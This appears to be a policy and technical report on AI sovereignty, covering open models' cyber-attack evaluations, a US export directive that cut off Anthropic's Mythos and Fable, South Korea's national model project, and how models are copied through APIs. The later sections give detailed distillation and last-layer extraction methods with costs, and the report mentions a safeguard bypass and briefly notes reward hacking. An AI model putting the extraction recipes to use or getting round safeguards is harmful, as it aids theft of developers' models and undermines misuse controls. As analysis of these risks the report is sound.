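General scores can hide a larger gap in one field. Governments now worry most about cyber ability, especially since Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026.

The most detailed test of an open model came on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution,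 which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

The institutes also tested how far the models could get in a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

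The simulated network was an easy target. It had no active defenders, the designers had deliberately left a path through it, and the models started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can break into a small, badly defended system by itself, but is little evidence of how it would do against a well-defended one. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than those of other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

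The institutes also tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, whereas ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The open model may therefore be more useful than the scores imply to a criminal without special access to a US model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened again. Epoch AI also found that, despite this lag, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers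 had published but not yet sent to users.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from open models. A country without access to the closed models doesn't get those months, because its defenders get the new abilities at the same time as attackers.

### The June 2026 directive

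Access to the strongest cyber models was uneven even before any government intervened. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The US government and AISI also had access. The European Union was offered access after talks, but most other governments were not.

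On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further, writing to Anthropic to require a licence before the company provided its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the department acted because of a way round the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers who used them through large cloud platforms.

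A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Otherwise, only approved US institutions could use the model. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The United States had controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew that rule in May. The June letter applied export law to the use of a model running on its developer's own machines. Lawyers who were told of the case regarded this as a first, because foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Affected customers usually had no claim under their contracts, since Anthropic was obeying the law.

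French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July that governments would probably tighten control of frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons".

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington because it could not rule out losing GPS. The comparison explains why an interruption of less than three weeks could affect national budgets. But Galileo had to match a service that changes slowly, whereas Fable will have improved by the time a country builds a substitute for today's version.

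### South Korea's competition and its moving target

South Korea has tested this problem more thoroughly than any other country outside the United States and China. It launched its national model project in June 2025 with a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Five teams began the competition. The first evaluation eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, the same month as a dispute over foreign components in the teams' models. The government then changed its rules to admit one more team, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place.

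The science ministry announced the results of the second evaluation on 18 August. The evaluation awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user tests. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage advanced, while Motif was eliminated.

Motif's Motif 3 model had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 47 to Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Motif filed an objection, saying that it wanted an explanation and was not trying to get back into the competition. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation. The lead shrank because the 100-point index counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, while scores from experts and users counted for 60.

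The ministry replied that it wanted models that were usable as well as high-performing, and that the companies had agreed to the criteria. Considering both is a reasonable way to choose a supplier for government offices, but it fits poorly with a target defined by the performance of the world's best models. It also left the project without its strongest model by that measure.

The ministry also said that South Korea was catching up. It put the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world at 16 points, down from 19 at the first evaluation, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. But the best Korean model was Motif 3, which scored 47. A 16-point gap implies a top score of 63, which puts the best remaining team, Upstage, 26 points behind. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index between versions, so a three-point difference between evaluations held months apart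 is weak evidence of progress unless both used the same version.

Read simply, the target was 95 per cent of 63, or about 60 points, and none of the teams came near it. The results were still good by the standards of national developers. All four models scored above the main European and Canadian ones, and Motif 3 ranked about sixth among the world's open-weight models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 reached the gold-medal standard on the problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Upstage's Solar Open 2 can take in a million tokens at once, or several hundred pages of documents. South Korea's results are therefore close to the best a smaller country can currently expect.

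For cyber defence, the government chose a cheaper route. In Lee's *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026), Bae describes a plan to fine-tune existing Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities, use the result in the public sector before the end of 2026, and then consider offering it to companies. Such a model is unlikely to find the flaws that Mythos can, given that Kimi K3 could not complete a single full exploit on ExploitBench, but it could still be useful. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first mostly don't require a frontier model, and that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

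Bae acknowledged that fine-tuning would not be enough to match Mythos. Korean developers were each receiving the equivalent of about 500 to 735 chips, and he estimated that a model of that class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

In October the government announced a separate frontier programme on that scale. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that it will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion won for training data. In return, the government will take a stake in the venture, possibly through a new company that brings the leading developers together, so that the public shares in any returns. Participating companies must match the government's investment with private funding. The programme is due to begin in March 2027.

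The original competition continues alongside the frontier programme. Nam reported that the ministry would choose the two finalists by the end of 2026, but The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* later gave February 2027. The finalists can join that programme or focus on models for particular industries.

Critics in South Korea disagree about what went wrong. Lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejects the government's explanation that the field has changed, because American and Chinese models were already improving when the project began. His criticism is fair because the project's target depended on other developers' progress. In the numerical example above, the smaller developer more than doubles its score in three years but remains exactly as far behind.

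Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thinks companies and public bodies will switch to the frontier model if that programme succeeds, leaving little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say which frontier it is aiming for and by when, because the frontier will be different next year. Choi would rather upgrade existing models than start again, and thinks smaller ones will remain useful. Choi is more persuasive than Lee on this last point, because a hospital or factory that needs a cheap model on its own server gains little from one that requires dozens of chips.

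### What a smaller state can choose to depend on

Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for states that are starting with little. They estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and they expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Such a cluster also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power and researchers most countries lack. South Korea has the engineers and is prepared to spend the money, but its 10,000 chips would be a tenth of the number in such a cluster, even if they are newer and faster. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, described the aim as a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open ones, which is more realistic than overtaking Anthropic or OpenAI.

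The cheapest way to use a frontier model is to buy access from the company that built it, but the June directive showed the weakness of relying on an ordinary contract. A government could try to negotiate a stronger agreement. Chatham House's longer study of the options for middle powers recommends formal agreements that specify access guarantees and when either side may suspend them. It cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that bargained well, using its capital and energy to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data-centre programme. In return, the Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

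An agreement would have to bind the US government as well as the company, because the government cut off supply in June. Even then, Washington might break the agreement in a crisis, when the other country would need it most. The first letter contained no exemption for allies. US companies earn a growing share of their income abroad, which gives them a reason to resist such orders, but Anthropic had that reason in June and still had to comply.

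Some countries have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. Chatham House suggests that countries develop a speciality of this kind and use it to bargain for long-term access to models. This would give them real leverage, but few governments can deliberately create a company like ASML, and countries can lose the companies they have. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

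A government can also leave training to others and control only where models run. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a national model would cost a few million more, and staff able to test and maintain these systems would cost tens of millions a year. South Korea's frontier programme costs many times as much. Domestic machines protect against a foreign order to switch off a service, provided there is a good model to run on them. But CNAS cautions that the country would still depend on American technology.

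A state that didn't build its own model would usually run an open-weight one, and the best of these are Chinese. They are now good enough for most office work, but their supply is less secure than it looks. In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights. China could also stop its companies from releasing them. In October it proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or help to find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

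Developers may also choose to limit abilities that defenders want. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model still beat its predecessor, so the loss to defenders was limited this time. But a government that relies on open weights for cyber defence has no say in what the next release leaves out.

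Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with enough hardware to run them, and not to assume that download sites will always be available. This is an inexpensive way to guard against a sudden ban, but a stored model still becomes outdated. By the estimates above, a government that could get no new releases would go from about half a year behind the frontier to about a year and a half behind within twelve months.

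Using several suppliers reduces the risk that any one of them will cut off service. Japan uses American chips and cloud services while paying for its own Japanese-language models, and Chatham House thinks this approach suits countries with Japan's level of technical skill. Staff have to make products from different suppliers work together and check contracts for less obvious terms that would tie them to one supplier. A country that buys from both the United States and China may find that neither trusts it with sensitive technology.

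Pooling resources would spread the cost of training, but Chatham House doubts that even the European Union will become a frontier leader this way. It expects shared projects to work best among countries that face a common threat and trust one another enough to enforce the rules. For cyber defence, its June comment recommends less expensive cooperation, in which middle powers share warnings, send joint response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. They could do this without agreeing on who trains a model, and it would give small countries some of the preparation time they lose without access to the best closed models.

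For most governments, the best value is domestic computing hardware and stored copies of open-weight models, with negotiated access to closed models for the few tasks that need them. South Korea can afford to train its own model as well, but the case for doing so depends on whether Moonshot and its Chinese competitors keep publishing their weights. If they do, South Korea may spend $3.5 billion on a model about as good as one it could have downloaded. If they stop, it would have one of the few models of that quality outside the United States and China, and the engineers to build the next one.

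## How a model is copied through its public interface

A government that cannot download a model may still be able to query it and train its own model on the answers. Outsiders can do the same to a national developer's hosted model. Nearly all copying of this kind is distillation, and the method depends mainly on what the API returns. Queries can also reveal some of a model's weights, though far too few to run it.

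### Choosing prompts and measuring the gain

Let M again be the teacher, M′ the student and N the query budget. The teacher answers each prompt xᵢ with yᵢ = M(xᵢ), and training makes the student more likely to respond to xᵢ with yᵢ. The copier then tests the student on new questions.

The prompts largely determine what the student can learn. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) distinguishes task-specific distillation, which targets one ability such as mathematics, from general distillation, which is meant to reproduce everything a chatbot does. General distillation needs prompts from many fields, so it usually requires a much larger budget. The campaigns Anthropic has reported concentrated on a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, coding and tool use.

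A copier with a narrow aim needs little starting material. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten trivia questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Other copiers choose prompts as they go. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a method that picks, at each step, the question the student model is most uncertain about, so the copier doesn't pay for answers the student could already give.

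*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the query budget from the data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts a copier has. Someone with only 1,000 good prompts can make 8,000 queries by collecting eight answers to each prompt and keeping the best.

To measure success, Dai and Dong subtract the student's usefulness U before the copying from its usefulness afterwards:

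gain = U(M′ after N queries) − U(M′ before any queries)

The subtraction matters because copiers usually start with a capable open-weight model, so a high score may only reflect what the student could already do before the copying.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its classic form. They observed that a model's probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information, because they show which things the model treats as similar. For example, a model that labels photographs may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far higher one than of being a carrot.

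Probabilities so close to zero have little influence on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide each score zᵢ by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores are 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 1 for "carrot". At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.74, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent. At a temperature of 5, they are 68, 21 and 11 per cent, so the student can easily learn that a car looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

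Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = a × T² × H(p_M, p_M′) + (1 − a) × H(c, p_M′ at T = 1)

Here p_M and p_M′ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, and c is the correct answer, if the copier knows it. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The weight a balances imitating the teacher against getting the answer right, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on imitation. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the imitation term's effect on the student's weights by about that factor.

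They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. They tuned that correction on the test set itself, which inflates the figure, but the smaller network had clearly learned a good deal about 3s from the probabilities the large one gave for images of other digits.

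A language model can learn in the same way, one token at a time. The copier needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer, and a student with the same vocabulary. Commercial APIs reveal a few top probabilities at most, so in practice this method suits developers who are shrinking their own models or training a student on an open-weight teacher.

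### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), worked out a version for machine translation that needs only text. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every complete answer y to a prompt x:

L = −Σ_y p_M(y | x) log p_M′(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible answers just 20 tokens long. The usual solution, which *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) sets out, is to replace the whole sum with the one answer ŷ that the teacher considers most likely:

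L ≈ −log p_M′(ŷ | x)

This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's text in place of a human's. The copier needs no special access or software. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, calls this "hard" or "offline" distillation, because the copier can collect all the answers first and train later. A provider that closes the copier's account therefore cannot stop the copier from training on answers it has already collected.

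The student sees one good answer to each prompt and learns nothing directly about the alternatives or the teacher's confidence. If the answers are short, it also doesn't see how the teacher reached them. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of language models in business, warns that such a student can match the teacher on typical questions but fail on longer problems or unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps. It may also pick up the teacher's systematic errors.

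### Learning from reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain the steps that a final answer leaves out. Adding them to each answer ŷ lets the student learn from every token of those steps, with the same loss as before.

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An early version's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek then assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and used them to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. These distilled models needed no reinforcement learning of their own, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they did better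 than small models DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. A small model apparently learns more from a strong model's worked solutions than from its own trial and error.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much a student model's performance depends on seeing the teacher's working. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. It solved 67.8 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems when trained on the full answers, but only 31.4 per cent when the working was removed from them. Removing the working did not harm its programming, presumably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

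The teacher's separate reasoning mode was off, so the working came from its ordinary answers. A provider that hides its model's reasoning traces but lets it explain its solutions therefore still reveals useful training material. But none of Jiang's ten experiments tests the student before training, so some of the difference may come from damage, because training on bare answers can make a student stop working through problems.

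### Using the teacher as a grader

A copier can also have the teacher judge the student's own answers. In reinforcement learning, the teacher's scores r₁ to r_G for several answers to one prompt then take the place of human ratings. DeepSeek's method calculates how far each score is from the average for its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. If all four are equally bad, the student learns nothing, so it must already be able to produce a good answer sometimes.

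Training a separate reward model to grade answers takes fewer queries than asking the teacher for every grade. To train one, DeepSeek showed its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, pairs of answers and asked four times per pair which was better, varying the order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference for the training data, which implies at least 264,000 judgements. DeepSeek owned both models, but a copier could send the same comparisons to another company's API.

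A student trained on the teacher's grades learns its preferences without copying its text, so in principle it could come to write better answers than the teacher. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to write answers that score well but are not good. For mathematics and code, it relied on automatic checks. A teacher is therefore most useful for grading writing and advice, where no such checks exist.

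### Six methods compared

Researchers usually test their methods on different models with different budgets, so their results are hard to compare. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on the same pair of models. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, returned only text, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

SeqKD is the plain text-only method described above. Model Leeching puts prompts into fixed templates and trains only on the final answer it extracts from each response. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest by using templates and following up on the teacher's answers. SODA, LoRD and GAD also use the student's own attempts. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own, and LoRD compares the teacher's answers with pairs of attempts by the student. GAD trains a second model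 to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers that pass as the teacher's.

Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six tests, which cover science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. To measure fidelity, they gave the teacher and student models the same 3,000 open-ended prompts and used another language model to compare the wording and meaning of the answers. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They tested four of the methods with three different numbers of queries and the other two only with 1,000 queries.

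| Method | Capability, 100 queries | Capability, 1,000 | Capability, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
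| LoRD | – | 57.4% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.8% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Capability hardly improved with more queries. Between 100 and 10,000 queries, SODA gained about half a point, SeqKD stayed level, and Model Leeching lost more than five points. These figures are averages, and scores varied widely between subjects. At 1,000 queries, GAD had the best score in school mathematics, 86 per cent, and by far the worst in general knowledge, 35 per cent.

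The six methods rank differently on **fidelity**. QEDKS stayed at 0.35 at every budget, which makes it the best of the six for someone who wants to use the copy to rehearse attacks on the original. Model Leeching's students could still answer test questions but no longer sounded like the teacher, as one would expect after training on extracted answers alone. SeqKD and SODA lost more than half their fidelity at 10,000 queries because their students had begun to repeat themselves. Over 40 per cent of the four-word sequences in a typical answer repeated earlier ones, compared with 12 per cent at the smaller budgets.

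These results don't show that copying fails. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the teacher or for the student before training, so nobody can calculate the gain as Dai and Dong define it. The student was already a finished chatbot from the same company as the teacher. With 100 queries, SeqKD adjusts the student's weights only three or four times, so the scores in that column are probably close to what the student would have achieved without training. The budgets were also tiny. At a dollar per million tokens, even 10,000 answers of the maximum length would have cost about $15.

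The methods ranked differently when the student was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as teacher, QEDKS scored 63.3 per cent for capability at 1,000 queries, while SeqKD and SODA scored under 58. QEDKS also led on fidelity, with 0.142 against −0.019 for SeqKD and 0.043 for SODA. Better questions may explain its lead, but so may heavier training. QEDKS goes through its examples twice and changes the weights in steps ten times the size of SeqKD's, and a base model has more to gain from heavier training.

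### What students fail to learn

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on answers from OpenAI's models. Two of the best known were Alpaca, from Stanford, and Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitations of ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the imitations did much worse on tests of factual knowledge. A Llama model with 13 billion weights answered 20 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly before imitation training, and 15 per cent after training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT answered 31 per cent correctly.

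The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the Llama model wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did; after training, it did so in 81 per cent. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. It also learned to avoid toxic language and to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Raters without specialist knowledge mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

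Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to use that knowledge. The imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so it could not add much new knowledge. It might even do harm, because training a model to repeat facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

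The "false promise" in the paper's title refers to copying all of ChatGPT's abilities at once. Narrow imitation worked much better. Trained on the 6,000 synthetic trivia questions, the same Llama model scored 27 per cent on that test, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

DeepSeek's students, two years later, fit this pattern better than they might seem to. They began as stronger base models, and they learned procedures for mathematics and programming, which need fewer new facts than a trivia quiz does. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap between teacher and student by having both attempt each problem eight times. The student has a knowledge gap if it never succeeds but the teacher sometimes does, and a precision gap if it succeeds occasionally but less often than the teacher. A precision gap should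 be easier to close, since the student only has to become more reliable at something it can already do.

The most detailed recent measurements are in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In the method it studies, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token, so the teacher corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Qwen3-8B students reached between 96 and 103 per cent of their teachers' scores on problems like those in training, but on harder competition problems they scored 2 to 16 per cent lower than before training.

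Some of those teachers had become worse at hard problems, so the students might have inherited the weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at both the easier and the hard problems. The student reached 99 per cent of Qwen3-32B's score on the easier tests but still finished almost 4 per cent below its own starting level on the hard ones.

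Combining skills was also difficult. A student trained separately on programming and on reading long documents improved at both, but did not improve at programming tasks that involved long documents. The losses on hard problems disappeared only when the researchers used a more capable teacher and broader training data. A copier using a commercial API would not even have the token probabilities, and would probably do no better with the same prompts.

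These results suggest that a few thousand school mathematics questions are not enough to copy a frontier model. However, the students did learn the tasks they practised, so the results are less reassuring for the owner of a model with one valuable speciality.

A larger teacher isn't always better. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights learned more from a specialist of the same size than from a general model with 14 billion. But when the specialist had overfitted to its subject, the student improved most on that subject and became much worse at everything else. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends first checking that the student performs better after distillation than before, then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates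 differ a lot.

### What 800,000 answers would cost

Suppose a copier wants a dataset as large as DeepSeek's, with 800,000 answers averaging 4,000 tokens, from an API that charges one dollar per million tokens:

800,000 × 4,000 = 3.2 billion tokens

3,200 million tokens × $1 per million = $3,200

The copier must also train the student. One pass through the data with an 8-billion-weight student takes about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is about 141 chip-hours at the speed SK Telecom achieved on its H200 chips. The table compares these costs with pretraining the same student on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for the larger Apertus model. Both training costs assume Nebius's October price of $5.40 an hour.

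| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 3.2 billion tokens | $3,200 |
| One pass of fine-tuning | 141 chip-hours | About $760 |
| Pretraining the student | 662,000 chip-hours | About $3.6 million |

The estimate leaves out prompts, staff and failed attempts, and it assumes a token price. If the API charged $15 per million tokens and the copier kept only one answer in four, the answers would cost $192,000, still only about 5 per cent of the cost of pretraining.

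Copying is this cheap only because someone else has already paid for the student's pretraining. The purchased answers amount to about one five-thousandth of the pretraining text. Training on them can help a model that can already do mathematics and handle several languages solve problems more reliably, but a network with random weights would learn very little from them. Buying enough answers to replace the pretraining text would cost $15 million at the same price, about four times the cost of pretraining.

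The need for a suitable base model excludes few copiers today, because they can download one for free. It would exclude many more if developers stopped releasing good base models. A country with its own pretrained model, such as South Korea, could still train that model on the outputs of any model it could query.

### Computing the last layer from the scores

Distillation gives the student weights of its own, whereas the attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers the teacher's last layer, W. That layer turns the model's internal state g(x), a list of h numbers, into scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary:

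z = W g(x)

A toy model has an internal state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. One prompt gives the tokens the scores (2, 1, 3, 1), and another gives them (1, 3, 4, −2). Every other list of scores the model can produce is a weighted sum of these two, such as (3, 4, 7, −1), which adds them together. An observer who sees only the scores can therefore tell that the internal state has two numbers.

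In a real model, the observer stacks the lists into a matrix Q, and h is its rank, the number of independent lists. Rounding makes the surplus directions tiny instead of exactly zero in size, so the researchers look for the point where the sizes suddenly drop. For GPT-2 Small, an open model with a nominal width of 768, the method gave 757, and the model turned out to be using only that many dimensions.

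Decomposing Q yields the last layer only up to a change of coordinates, as WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. No number of queries can remove G entirely, because the model would produce identical scores if its last layer were WG and its internal state were G⁻¹g(x). *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down G. Many models rescale their internal states to lie on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

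To reconstruct the scores from OpenAI's API, the researchers combined the logarithms of the five highest probabilities with the option of adding a number b to any token's score. Each log-probability y is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response. Subtracting one from another cancels this amount. For a boosted token i and an ordinary reference token R:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − b

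One query could therefore reveal four new scores relative to the reference. A full list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries, but each would be very short.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models in early 2024. They did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, so the costs for those three are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
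|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was less than 0.001, once the researchers had allowed for G.

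In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from getting probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts, which removed a useful shortcut for the attack. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack is about ten times cheaper when customers can both see probabilities and adjust scores, so a provider can make it much less attractive by forbidding the combination. Even if the provider hides probabilities altogether, a customer who can still adjust scores can raise one token's score until it overtakes another's and infer the original difference between them, though this takes about 15 times as many queries per score.

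The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not simple linear maps. In Llama 7B, the last layer holds about 2 per cent of the weights. The width it reveals helps in estimating a rival model's size, but someone who wants a working copy would do better to buy worked answers. The $12 it cost to extract babbage's last layer would buy 3,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each, at a dollar per million tokens. A third as many examples have been enough to fine-tune a highly capable model.

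## The distillation campaigns reported from 2024 to 2026

Answers from a frontier model are cheap enough that a developer may buy them and train on them without permission. US companies and officials have accused eight Chinese developers of doing this, some with far more than the 800,000 answers priced above. The accusers hold most of the evidence and have published only summaries, so outsiders can test the claims mainly by checking whether the details agree with one another and with public information.

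### The first accusations

In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence.

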